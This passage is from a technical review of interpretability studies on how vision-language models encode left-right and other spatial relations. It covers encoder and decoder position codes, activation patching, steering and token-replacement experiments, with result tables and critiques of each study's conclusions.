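On squares, Qwen2-VL-7B kept about 40% of its advantage over guessing. To see where this remaining ability came from, the researchers repeated the swap of the squares' tokens in the altered pictures. This time the swap changed the answer, but only in decoder layers 11 to 20. The tokens no longer differed in position when they entered the decoder, so the decoder must have worked out their order itself and stored it on the squares' tokens.

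The encoder appears to be the model's main source for left and right, with the decoder as a backup. When the encoder's signal is present, the order the decoder stores on the squares' tokens has little influence on the answer. Without that signal, the model relies on the decoder's version and makes many more mistakes. The decoder's version records little beyond the order of the squares, whereas the encoder's also records their place in the picture.

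The experiment doesn't show that the decoder starts this work only when the encoder's signal is missing, as the word "backup" might suggest. The decoder could compute the order every time, with the encoder's signal usually overriding its result. For squares in a column, Kelly Cui and colleagues report a stronger signal in the same middle layers, which they interpret as the decoder adding to what the encoder supplies.

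The alteration also removes position information more completely in some models than in others. If the empty picture is a single colour, all its patches are identical when they enter Qwen2-VL's encoder, and rotary codes can't make them differ because attention only averages identical vectors. Gemma's encoder adds position information to every patch, even in an empty picture. Background tokens on the left would still encode that they are on the left, so part of Gemma's 57% may come from the encoder after all. A model that had lost only the positions should score about 33% by naming one of the objects at random. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 19%, so the alteration probably also made the objects harder to recognise.

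Two models behaved differently from Qwen2-VL-7B:

- In Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping strips at the decoder's input did nothing, but swapping them from layer 1 onwards changed the answer. This fits the model's design, which adds vectors from inside the encoder at the first decoder layers.
- In Pixtral-12B, swapping strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which the decoder's own signal appeared after the removal. Here the decoder seems to do most of the work.

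Kelly Cui and colleagues suggest that Pixtral's reliance on the weaker source may explain its poor scores on the drawn pictures. However, the model answers 90% of their questions about photographs correctly, so the drawings themselves or the wording of the prompt may be the cause.

### Mirroring the position code

The experiments with squares change what the image tokens contain after the encoder has finished. Enhao Cui, Junzhi Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, intervened earlier, on the position code itself. They left every pixel alone and gave each patch the column number it would have in a mirror image:

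new column = W − 1 − old column

Here W is the number of columns, which are numbered from zero, so in a grid of 32 columns the leftmost patch gets number 31. The researchers then flipped the photograph itself, asked the same question, and checked whether the two answers matched. If the answers match, changing the position code was enough to produce the answer the model gives for a flipped image.

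The test used 383 left-right questions from CV-Bench, a public benchmark. Each question had two options. The first two columns of results in the table cover all the questions. The other two cover only those that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped photograph.

| Model | Original answer matches flipped photo | Answer with mirrored encoder code matches flipped photo | Answers changed by mirroring encoder code | Answers changed by mirroring decoder code |
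|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.0% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 1.2% |

Part of this result follows from how an encoder is built. Apart from the position code, it treats a patch almost the same wherever the patch lies, so mirroring the code is close to moving every patch to the other side. The experiment also shows that the other possible sources matter little. When the researchers did the opposite and flipped the pixels but restored the original column numbers, 84.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers differed from its answers for the flipped photograph.

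The near-zero effect of mirroring the decoder's position code is weaker evidence in Qwen2.5-VL than in InternVL3. Qwen2.5-VL's decoder stores the column number in parts of the vector that rotate so slowly that mirroring it turns no angle by more than 0.0062 radians in an image 36 tokens wide. In InternVL3-2B, mirroring turned the angles by 0.32 radians on average, and 97.5% of the answers still stayed the same. Reversing the order in which each row's tokens enter the decoder also changed few answers: 2.9% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2.0% in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B.

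### Does the mirror reverse the answer or just disturb it?

When there are only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the one expected from mirroring. Enhao Cui and colleagues therefore rearranged the encoder's column numbers in other ways. Shifting them by half the width of the picture changed 78% to 84% of the answers, nearly as many as mirroring them did. Random rearrangements changed the answer more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. But even those that kept the order changed 17% to 44% of the answers, so disturbance accounts for a substantial part of the effect.

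They also used What'sUp, a set of photographs of object pairs in controlled arrangements, where the options are left, right, on and under. The mirror changed 72% to 95% of left-right answers to the opposite side, depending on the model. A model picking at random among the three wrong options would choose the opposite side a third of the time. Random rearrangements in the Qwen models mostly produced the opposite side less often than that, while the half-width shift had much the same effect as the mirror.

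The shift helps explain what information the models use from the code. If two objects are both in the left half of a picture, the shift keeps their order but makes both appear to be on the right. InternVL3-2B changed its answer for 97% of the pairs whose order the shift kept, compared with 83% of those whose order it reversed. It therefore seems to rely heavily on which half an object is in, which is a poor way to judge whether one object is left of another. The other models responded more to the order. Both patterns fit Kelly Cui and colleagues' finding that the encoder records place as well as order.

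Answers that are not multiple-choice give further support. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked to draw a box around an object described as being on the left or right, its box under the mirror overlapped well with its box for the flipped photograph in 57% of cases. Its box for the unaltered input did so in 4%. The mirror also lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy on counting questions by 16 and 18 points, which flipping the photograph did not.

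In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the effect comes almost entirely from the four encoder layers that connect all the patches. Mirroring the code in only those four layers changed as many answers as mirroring it in all 32. Mirroring it in the last layer alone changed 72.5% of answers, while mirroring it in all 28 layers with windowed attention changed 6.7%. The encoder applies the code again in every layer, so these results identify the layers where applying it affects the answer, but the direction may first appear in the vectors at a different layer.

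### How far the two studies agree

Both groups, using different models and interventions, find that the encoder supplies most of the information about left and right, but they disagree somewhat about the decoder's contribution. When Enhao Cui and colleagues removed the column information from the encoder's code, accuracy on left-right questions fell to between 48% and 50%, which is chance with two options. Accuracy on up-down questions changed by at most 5.6 points, so the models could still recognise the objects. If the decoder were a useful backup, it should have raised the left-right score above chance, as it did for Kelly Cui and colleagues' squares.

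The decoder's position codes and token order may still have a small effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered a few questions correctly in both orientations (47 and 44 respectively), and mirroring the codes and token order together changed about 30% of those answers. The decoder may be able to order three isolated squares on a plain background but rarely two objects in a cluttered photograph. The studies also used different models, and Enhao Cui and colleagues did not test Pixtral, where the decoder appears to matter most.

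### When the model doesn't need the image

Searching for the source of a spatial answer assumes that the answer depends on the image. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* by replacing each photograph with a blank grey image of the same size. The questions came from ViewSpatial-Bench and asked where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy when choosing between two options, and the accuracy of a probe trained on the last prompt token.

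| Relation | With the photograph | With a grey image | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.4% | 49.4% | 84.9% |
| Above or below | 58.5% | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| In front or behind | 31.4% | 45.1% | 77.2% |

Left-right answers depend on the image, since accuracy falls to chance without it, but above-below answers don't, even though the probe decodes them most accurately. Liao and colleagues also steered the model along its above-below direction. This raised accuracy by 21 points with the original image and by 19 with the grey one, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the image, although it could look like recovered hidden knowledge. A photograph from a different question gave the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on the grey image being unusual.

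Liao and colleagues' explanation for the above-below answers, a habit of saying "above", can't be complete. After they weighted "above" and "below" questions equally, the model scored 70% with a grey image, whereas always saying "above" would score 50%. The model must be able to guess some answers from the objects' names, as it could for a lamp and a floor. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.6% on these questions, and Liao and colleagues report that the other models' scores on them also barely depended on the image. If so, the questions are a poor test of whether a model can see which object is higher.

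Liao and colleagues tested 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and found the left-right result in all 11 "capable" ones. The other three, SmolVLM-2.2B, SpaceQwen-3B and Gemma-3-4B, scored near 50% on left-right questions even with the photograph.

The above-below result also depends on the task. On What'sUp, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 99.5% of questions about whether an object is on or under a table, but only 47.6% when given the wrong photograph. Mirroring the encoder's row numbers changed 78% to 84% of the on-under answers in the three models that Enhao Cui and colleagues tested this way, but only 51% to 70% of the above-below answers on CV-Bench. If mirroring merely disrupted a model and left it guessing between two options, about half of its answers would change.

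The front-behind result is odd because the model does worse with the photograph than without it. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model detects depth correctly but uses it with the wrong sign. Rewording the question as "closer" or "farther" didn't help. Yet the same model scored 72.8% on similar questions about distance from the camera in another benchmark, 3DSRBench, and 99.5% on front-behind questions in What'sUp. Liao and colleagues suspect a conflict between conventions for "front". An unusual convention in ViewSpatial-Bench's answer labels could also produce these scores, and checking a sample of the labels by hand would be a simple test.

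Liao and colleagues also found that a probe trained on the average of all the image tokens does poorly at every layer, and they argue from this that the decoder assembles the direction. But the result isn't evidence against the encoder. When the image comes before the question, its tokens can't indicate which object the question is about, so their average would predict the answer badly even if the encoder had recorded every object's position.

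### The embedding-norm explanation

The vectors for image tokens are much longer (have a larger norm) than those for words. In March 2025, researchers working on LLaVA-1.5-7B proposed that this length makes the decoder's position codes ineffective, and that VLMs are bad at spatial questions as a result. In support, they found that shuffling the image tokens barely changed accuracy on CV-Bench. When they rescaled the vectors and retrained the model, accuracy on their own synthetic spatial test rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. It rose to 64.8% when they also gave the decoder vectors from the middle of the encoder.

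The evidence supports the observation about shuffling better than it supports the explanation. Enhao Cui and colleagues also found that the decoder makes little use of its own codes for left and right, but Qwen3-VL-4B still answers 93% of the left-right questions correctly, so a model can ignore these codes without being bad at the task. The larger gain from adding encoder vectors also fits the view that the encoder is the main source of left-right information. The proposed mechanism has a problem too, because LLaVA's decoder rescales every vector to a standard size before computing queries and keys. The length of the input vectors therefore can't suppress the codes as directly as the explanation requires.

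Nobody has shown that vector length is harmless in LLaVA-1.5, and the later experiments used other models. Shuffling the tokens in LLaVA-1.5 sharply lowered its accuracy on the synthetic test, so its decoder uses their positions for some questions. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* (2026) instead attributes LLaVA's spatial errors to the encoder's training and to the flattening of the image into a one-dimensional sequence. Adding two-dimensional position codes to fix this raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others.

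A missing position signal seems less likely to explain the errors that remain in newer models. Enhao Cui and colleagues took questions that the models had got wrong and swapped the two objects, which reversed the correct answer. The models repeated the same relation in 64% to 93% of cases. SpatialLadder, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, does better on these questions. Combining its decoder with the original encoder preserved the whole improvement, so in this case training had improved how the decoder used the encoder's output.

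## How does the model connect a position with the object it is asked about?

To say whether a cup is to the left of a plate, a model has to connect each object with its place, not just detect which places are occupied. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, and only the pairing differs. Keeping track of such pairings is called the binding problem.

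Several research groups have found evidence that VLMs work out where an object is, then use that position to look up the object's other features or to compare the object with another one. The groups found the position signal that matters in different places: the image tokens, the object's name in the question, and the last prompt token.

### First the place, then the colour

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how Qwen2-VL-7B completes a description. Suppose a red square is on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue". To separate the attention heads that find the remaining object's place from those that fetch its colour, they patched heads at the last prompt token. They kept the prompt the same and used two kinds of second picture:

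- **The same objects with their sides swapped.** The answer is still "blue", so a head that carries the colour has the same output for both pictures. A head that carries the position does not, because the blue circle is now on the left. Patching that head should direct the model to the left of the original picture, where it finds the red square and answers "red".
- **A new object in the same place.** A green triangle replaces the blue circle. The position is now the same in both pictures and the colour differs, so patching a head that carries the colour should change the answer to "green".

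The score for each head is the amount by which the patch moves the logits towards the expected answer:

score = (expected − original, with the patch) − (expected − original, without it)

Here "expected" and "original" are the logits of the two answers. When scores were averaged over 50 samples, the high-scoring heads were mainly in layers 18 to 21 for the swapped-sides test and layers 21 to 27 for the new-object test. In pictures of four objects, the top position heads attended mostly to the words describing the previous object, and the top colour heads attended to the image tokens of the object the model was about to describe.

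Because the swapped-sides test uses only two objects, it can't distinguish a signal for "the target is on the left" from one for "I have already described the object on the right". The position heads' attention to earlier descriptions is consistent with both interpretations.

Kelly Cui and colleagues found the same order of steps in Qwen2-VL-7B with a question that can't be answered by elimination. In the first run, the question asked for the colour of the square to the left of the middle one, and the answer was red. In the second run, the squares had different colours, the question asked about the right-hand square, and the answer was black. They copied the last prompt token's vector from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Up to layer 19, the answer stayed red. Copying at layers 20 to 22 changed it to blue, the colour of the right-hand square in the *first* picture, so the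 copied vector specified a place but not yet a colour. From layer 23, the answer was black. The other four models showed the same three phases. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the place transferred at layers 22 to 25 of 36.

In this experiment, the reference square is always in the middle, so "to the right" and "third in the row" always mean the same square. The vector may therefore carry the word "right" from the question rather than a position the model has worked out from the picture. Assouel and colleagues' test rules out that explanation for their task because both runs had the same prompt. In Kelly Cui and colleagues' task, a longer row would help distinguish the two explanations, since the second square could then be either left of the third or right of the first.

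### Swapping the keys

A head reads mainly the image tokens whose keys match its query, so if the colour heads search by position, changing the position information in the keys should lead them to the wrong object. Assouel and colleagues tested this on pictures of four objects in a 2 by 2 grid, with the prompt "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". For two places A and B, they calculated

D = average over many images of (key at B − key at A)

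new key at A = key at A + D

new key at B = key at B − D

Averaging over images with different objects removes most of what is specific to any one object and leaves the difference between the two places. The edit doesn't change the values, which carry the colours that the heads copy.

When the swap was applied from layer 21 onwards, it made the model name the other object's colour with 93% to 99% success, depending on the pair of places. It worked much less well when applied only before layer 21 or in all layers. Swapping in all layers includes the layers where the swap works best, so the changes in earlier layers must interfere with it.

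The question names a shape, so the model has to locate that shape before it can search by position. Assouel and colleagues found heads in layers 15 to 17 that seem to do this. These heads attend from the words describing an object to that object's image tokens, and patching them at those words changes the answer in the way we would expect if they retrieve the object's position. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) also reports a small set of heads that connect descriptions to image regions. When those heads were masked, the model still produced a correctly formatted box, but in the wrong place.

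The positions also have an order. When Qwen2-VL-7B listed four objects in a 2 by 2 grid, it always began at the upper left and went row by row. In every case, swapping the keys changed which object it named first. The object counts that Hasani and colleagues report tend to rise in the same order.

### When objects look alike

VLMs make more binding errors when objects share colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues tested this with grids of nine objects, asking the model to describe the one object missing from a caption. Qwen2-VL-7B was right 99% of the time when every object had its own colour and shape, and 89% of the time when the nine objects combined three colours with three shapes. The position signal was also weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, both at the words of the caption and at the last prompt token.

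They then tried to repair the signal by replacing the last prompt token's vector at layer 18 with an average from pictures whose objects were more distinct and whose target was in the same place. Accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. With 16 objects, it rose from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% when the objects were more distinct. The repair recovered about half of the loss in both cases.

The researchers chose the average using the target's true position, so the repair gave the model the correct position. The gain shows that the later heads can often fetch the right features once they have a clear position. Some of the corrected errors may not have begun with a wrong position, because a strong correct signal might also outweigh a fault elsewhere. Some of the remaining errors could come from the fetching step, and others from position heads in layers 19 to 21, which still add their own weaker signal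 after the repair.

### A position attached to the object's name

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues looked for the position signal in the words of the question. They asked questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about a photograph and its mirror image. At one layer, they copied activations from the mirrored run into the original run, for all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or only the object words. They measured how much of the mirror's effect the copied activations reproduced:

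belief shift = (P original − P patched) / (P original − P mirrored)

P is the model's score for the answer that is correct for the original photograph. A value of 0 means patching had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as mirroring the whole photograph.

The image tokens affected the answer strongly in early layers and less with depth, while the text tokens had more effect in later layers. The object words on their own affected the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. One would expect this if "dog" and "cat" receive the animals' positions from the image tokens and later tokens then get the positions from those words.

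The control experiment, in which Kang and colleagues changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, adds little. The belief shift swung between about −20 and 20, which they interpret as noise, in contrast to the clear effect of mirroring. But the belief shift is a ratio, and changing the colours should hardly affect a left-right answer, so the denominator is close to zero and even a tiny change produces a huge value.

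To extract the signal itself, they placed objects on a 4 by 4 grid over random backgrounds and recorded the activation a(o, i, j) at the word for object o when it was in cell (i, j). They then removed what the word's activation has in common across all the cells:

average(o) = sum of a(o, i, j) over all 16 cells / 16

signal(o, i, j) = a(o, i, j) − average(o)

signal(i, j) = average of signal(o, i, j) over all objects

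For "cup", the first step gives a vector for the word that doesn't depend on where the cup is. Subtracting it leaves the part that changes with the cup's position, and averaging over objects removes anything specific to cups. In the middle layers of most models, the 16 resulting signals formed a rough grid when projected onto their left-right and up-down directions. The activations for the words "left" and "right" each lay nearer the signals for cells on the matching side.

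The signals also help explain some errors. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B gave wrong answers about photographs, the signals at the two object words tended to place the objects in the wrong order. Adding the correct signals at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic pictures by 13.4 percentage points. Adding them in Llama's middle layers raised accuracy by only about one point, perhaps because Llama already made fewer mistakes.

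### What the steering result can show

Kang and colleagues next tried to reverse the answers of 11 models by steering, which meant adding a position signal to an object word and subtracting the signal for the mirrored position. This reversed the model's preference between the right answer and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The rates differed considerably between models.

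The high rate with random vectors is a sign of how disruptive the intervention is. Guessing changes about half of the answers, so random vectors would produce a rate of 29.5% if they reduced the model to guessing on roughly 59% of the questions.

Kang and colleagues scaled each position signal to five times the length of the word's own activation. They say that subtracting the mirrored signal brings the length back down, but it probably increases it. The signals are measured from the average over all positions, so those for left and right should point in roughly opposite directions, and subtracting one from the other could produce a vector up to ten times as long as the original activation. Since later layers rescale their input, little of the original word would remain in what they receive.

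Disruption alone can't push the rate much above 50%, so the median of 64% shows that the direction of the vector matters. The evidence is weaker for some models. In a related test, steering the object words reversed 81% and 72% of answers in two Qwen models, but 46% and 48% in two LLaVA models. Adding the same signals to the words "left" and "right" in the question reversed about 48% of answers in each Qwen model, so the effect was not confined to object words.

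The comparison also favours the position signals because Kang and colleagues reported the three layers where position steering worked best in each model and took the random vectors' results from those same layers. The steering results are good evidence that many models *can* read a position from an object word. They give little evidence of how much a signal of normal size contributes to an ordinary answer. The mirror swap is better evidence for that because it uses activations the model itself produced.

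Kang and colleagues suggest that the signals also help with questions about colour. They compared pictures in which the objects stayed in place but had different colours. In the middle layers, copying the activations of the colour words affected the answer much more than copying those of other words. They infer that each colour word holds the location of its colour, which the model matches to the location of the object. But this test would give the same result if each colour word instead held the identity of the object with that colour.

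### Does the model need an exact location?

A model could answer a left-right question by finding the edges of both objects and comparing them, or by using a rough idea of where each object is. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how well LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B locate objects with how well they judge spatial relations. For each of 614 photographs from What'sUp, the model had to draw a box around the target object and another around the reference object, and separately choose the relation between them from four options.

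They then replaced an object's image tokens with an average image token before the decoder received them. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores for boxes are average success rates at three levels of strictness.

| Tokens replaced | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and a one-token margin | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
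| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and a one-token margin | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

When Liu and colleagues replaced the target's tokens, the model could rarely draw an accurate box around the target but could still almost always give the relation. Replacing the margin as well lowered relation accuracy further, to 89.7%, compared with 94.5% when they replaced the same number of random tokens. They conclude that the relation depends on the rough layout around the objects and doesn't require precise boundaries.

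The evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen. With nothing replaced, LLaVA-1.5-7B chose the right relation 24.8% of the time, which is about chance with four options, so it showed no ability that a replacement could disrupt. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached only 40.2%.

Even for Qwen, the result has two possible explanations besides the model having a rough location for each object. First, Kelly Cui and colleagues found that the encoder spreads information about position into background tokens, so after a cup is replaced, the tokens around it may still indicate that a cup was there and where. Second, the photographs contain only two main objects, and Liu and colleagues replaced one at a time. If the plate is on the right, the model can infer that the cup is on the left without locating the cup. Replacing both objects together, or using photographs with a third object, would test whether it does.

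Blocking attention gave a more mixed result. When Liu and colleagues stopped every token after the image from attending to the object tokens in all layers, Qwen became much worse at both tasks, so it does normally use the information at those positions. After the replacement, the decoder may have rebuilt some of the missing information there from neighbouring tokens. When attention was blocked, that information couldn't reach the tokens after the image.

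Liu and colleagues also argue that models represent position before they compute the spatial relation. In Qwen, a probe for position did best around layer 10, while the correct relation began to rank first in the logit lens after layer 19. But the probe predicted which grid cell each image token came from. A token's cell is the same in every picture, so the probe could succeed even if the model hadn't located an object.

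To find the heads involved, they used photographs from which an image editor had removed the target. They patched heads one at a time from the original photograph and measured how much of the lost performance each restored:

mediation fraction = (L removed − L patched) / (L removed − L original)

L is higher when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. The heads that mattered most for relations in Qwen were in layers 16 to 20. Only two of the top ten were also in the top ten for drawing boxes, and the two top-50 lists shared only three heads.

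Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the two tasks use largely separate heads, but the figures are more mixed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share about three on average, and two random lists of ten would share 0.13. The overlap of two in the top ten is therefore well above chance, though the rankings further down may be mostly noise, since they come from at most 50 pairs of photographs. Disabling the heads most important for boxes also substantially reduced accuracy on relations, so the tasks do share some machinery.

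### When does a position signal change the answer?

Even if an object word carries the right position, the model may not use it. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, call it "transport" when changing a position signal at a particular layer and token changes the answer. They asked ten models which quarter of a photograph contained a named object, with the answers lettered A to D. For each quarter, they averaged the activations at the object's name, then shifted the activation for a new photograph:

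new activation = activation + α × (average for target quarter − average for true quarter)

The score is how often the model switched to the target's letter, minus how often it did so after a random shift of the same length. The object's name comes before the list of options in this question, so the causal mask prevents the name from carrying the answer letter. The shift must therefore work through the position.

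When the prompt asked for only a letter, a shift at the object word changed some answers in all ten models. A shift along the perpendicular direction, or at a different word, had almost no effect. Wang and Xu then added the same shift at the last prompt token. The table gives the largest effects they found in four models on photographs from the GQA dataset, with α = 5 and measurements at every fourth layer.

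| Model | Object word | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7 points, layer 8 | 32.2 points, layer 20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.7 points, layer 8 | 34.7 points, layer 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 11.2 points, layer 12 | 45.5 points, layer 20 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 31.5 points, layer 12 | 3.5 points, layer 0 |

In the first three models, the object word matters in earlier layers and the last prompt token in later ones. The direction came from object words, but shifting along it also worked at the last prompt token, so both places seem to store position in a partly shared form. In Janus, the same shift at the last prompt token made the target answer less likely from layer 4 onwards.

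Wang and Xu conclude that position signals are present in early layers but affect the answer only from the middle of the decoder. Their data only partly support this. On GQA, shifting the object word at layer 4 already changed about 8% of answers in all four models, and two of the models peaked at layer 8. They also didn't measure how well the early layers encode position, relying on Kang and colleagues for that. If the position signal is weak in an early layer, the averages for the four quarters will differ little, and the shift will be small too.

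A signal can also remain after the model no longer uses it. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shifting the object word at layer 20 changed almost nothing, whereas shifting the last prompt token had its largest effect at that layer. A probe could read the position from the word's vector at layer 24 if the vector still contains it, as it may, but the answer no longer depends on it.

In other cases the signal affects the logits without changing the answer, so counting only changed answers would make it look unused. When the prompt told InternVL3-8B to reason step by step, the shift raised the target letter's logit by 0.42 but changed no answers.

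Janus was Wang and Xu's main example of a signal with no effect on behaviour. Shifting its object word had a large effect on the next-letter scores, but when they let the model write out its answer, its accuracy stayed at exactly 50%. They suggest that Janus answers in some other way. But they ran the written-answer test at layer 16, where the shift also had almost no effect on Janus's next-letter scores on GQA. Repeating the test at layer 12 would show whether the shift really affects the scores without affecting the written answers.

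The strength of the shift matters here too. With α = 1, the actual difference between the averages, shifting the object word changed only 1.1% of answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.7% in InternVL3-8B and 5.3% in Janus, after subtracting the random rate. With α = 5, the figures were 11.9%, 16.4% and 33.3%. A normal-sized signal at the object word therefore rarely decides the answer by itself, perhaps because other tokens still carry the true position.

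### Do the accounts conflict?

The three locations are compatible if they are stages of one process, in which the encoder supplies the positions, the object's name receives that object's position, and the last prompt token receives the information needed for the answer from the name. The layers roughly fit this order. In Qwen2-VL-7B, heads in layers 15 to 17 connect descriptions with places, and the last prompt token carries a place by layers 20 to 22. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has the same number of decoder layers, the influence of the object word ends at about the layer where the influence of the last prompt token peaks.

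The type of question explains another apparent disagreement. Kang and colleagues found that the image tokens lose their influence in the middle layers, but Kelly Cui and colleagues could still change the answer by swapping strips of image tokens as late as layer 24. Kang and colleagues asked a left-or-right question, which the model can answer once it has both positions. Kelly Cui and colleagues asked for a colour, so the model had to return to the image tokens after finding the correct place. Asking both questions about the same pictures, in one model, would test this explanation.

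Two results for Qwen2-VL-7B are harder to reconcile. Assouel and colleagues redirected the model to the wrong object by editing keys only at the objects' own tokens. Kelly Cui and colleagues swapped the objects' own tokens and found no reliable change at any layer unless they also swapped the background. Each object covered four tokens in both studies, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the disagreement. The questions might, since one study named the object's shape and the other described its position relative to another object. The edits also differed, and the average difference between keys that Assouel and colleagues used may be a cleaner signal than the difference in a single swapped token. Applying both edits to the same pictures and questions would show which of these matters.

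It is also unclear how much of the position information passes through the object words. Enhao Cui and colleagues propose a chain from the encoder's position code to the image tokens and then to the decoder's middle layers, but they haven't tested the whole chain. They cite patching experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B which suggest that the answer draws on the words of the question rather than directly on the image tokens. None of the studies described here blocked the last prompt token from attending to the object words to see whether the position information still reached it. The small effect of a normal-sized shift at the object word suggests that some of the information would.

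A complete account would also need to explain how the model tells which object is the target and which is the reference. "Is the cup left of the plate?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" involve the same two positions but have opposite answers. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) traces how location signals at the question's words interact with these roles. Wang and Xu's question about quarters of the picture names only one object, so it doesn't involve them.

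## How does the model recognise and locate an object?

A model can't compare the positions of a cup and a plate unless it recognises both. In 2024, Neo and colleagues looked for the information LLaVA-1.5-7B uses to identify an object. The decoder could get this information from the image tokens that cover the object or from register tokens, a few background tokens with unusually long vectors. Other researchers had suggested that register tokens hold a summary of the whole image.

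### Removing an object's tokens

Neo and colleagues replaced chosen image tokens with an average token computed from 50,000 other photographs. They checked whether the model still included the object when describing the picture, confirmed it was there when asked, and correctly answered questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
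|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and a one-token border (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Tokens with the highest gradients (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The object's own region clearly matters most. But the paper's main figure, a drop of over 70%, was reached only when the border was removed too, and even then not on the yes/no question. When only the object's tokens were removed, the model still answered correctly at least two-thirds of the time. The sample may also be small. The exact percentages for object tokens in the first two tests are all multiples of 1/39, so they could come from as few as 39 images, although the full dataset had 4,318.

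Later experiments confirmed the main result in other models but showed that the location of the information is more complicated. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed image tokens from LLaVA models and found that the models name an object using only some of its tokens, along with some from the background.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, offer a reason why register tokens matter so little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these tokens are almost identical from one photograph to the next, so they carry little information about any particular one. A larger group, about 30% of all image tokens, also varies little between images. Removing that group raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

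### Image tokens that resemble words

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In 170 photographs with large objects, an average of 23.7% of an object's tokens decoded to its name at the best layer for each image, typically around layer 26. Some tokens decoded to more specific words, such as "diam" (probably for "diamond") and "cross" on a patterned sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was only 6.5%.

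This was surprising because nobody had trained LLaVA to predict words at the image positions. Neo and colleagues concluded that the decoder gradually refines image tokens towards words. The apparent refinement may be partly an effect of the logit lens, which detects information in the format of the model's output. Fan and colleagues compared each image token with the vectors that represent words at the decoder's input. About 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box already matched its name before the first decoder layer, and about 10% did after the seventh.

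*LatentLens* (2026) compares image tokens with words as they appear in phrases, and it also finds readable content at the input. For one token, the closest phrases described a bear's paws in "swirling grass", a plane's tail with "white swirls" and a cat's "frizzy" tail. These phrases describe different objects that share something like a texture. For the same token, the logit lens gave "cir", "faucet" and "rawn".

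If the encoder has already largely recognised the objects in an image, the decoder may not need to process the image tokens much further. Fan and colleagues tested this by training a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which attention could no longer update the image tokens, though text tokens could still attend to them. Its score on general visual questions stayed at 58.7, but its score for locating described objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Locating an object therefore seems to depend much more on image tokens exchanging information inside the decoder than answering general questions does.

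The decoder can also use more than one route to carry an object's identity to the answer. When Neo and colleagues stopped the last prompt token from attending to the object and its border in layers 15 to 24, LLaVA kept 82% of its performance on the open questions. It kept 67% even when they blocked this attention in every layer, so much of the information must have reached the last token through other tokens.

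### Naming an object and drawing a box around it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared the two abilities. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B to list the objects in a photograph, choosing from a fixed set of categories, and separately to give the coordinates of a box around a named object. They scored each box by its overlap with the correct box, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The localisation score is the average success rate at overlap thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

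They then replaced image tokens with an average token, as Neo and colleagues had done.

| Model and task | Nothing replaced | Object | Object and border | Similar number of random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | 35.3% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 35.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, name | 58.1% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 56.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, box | 47.0% | 7.4% | 0.6% | 45.3% |
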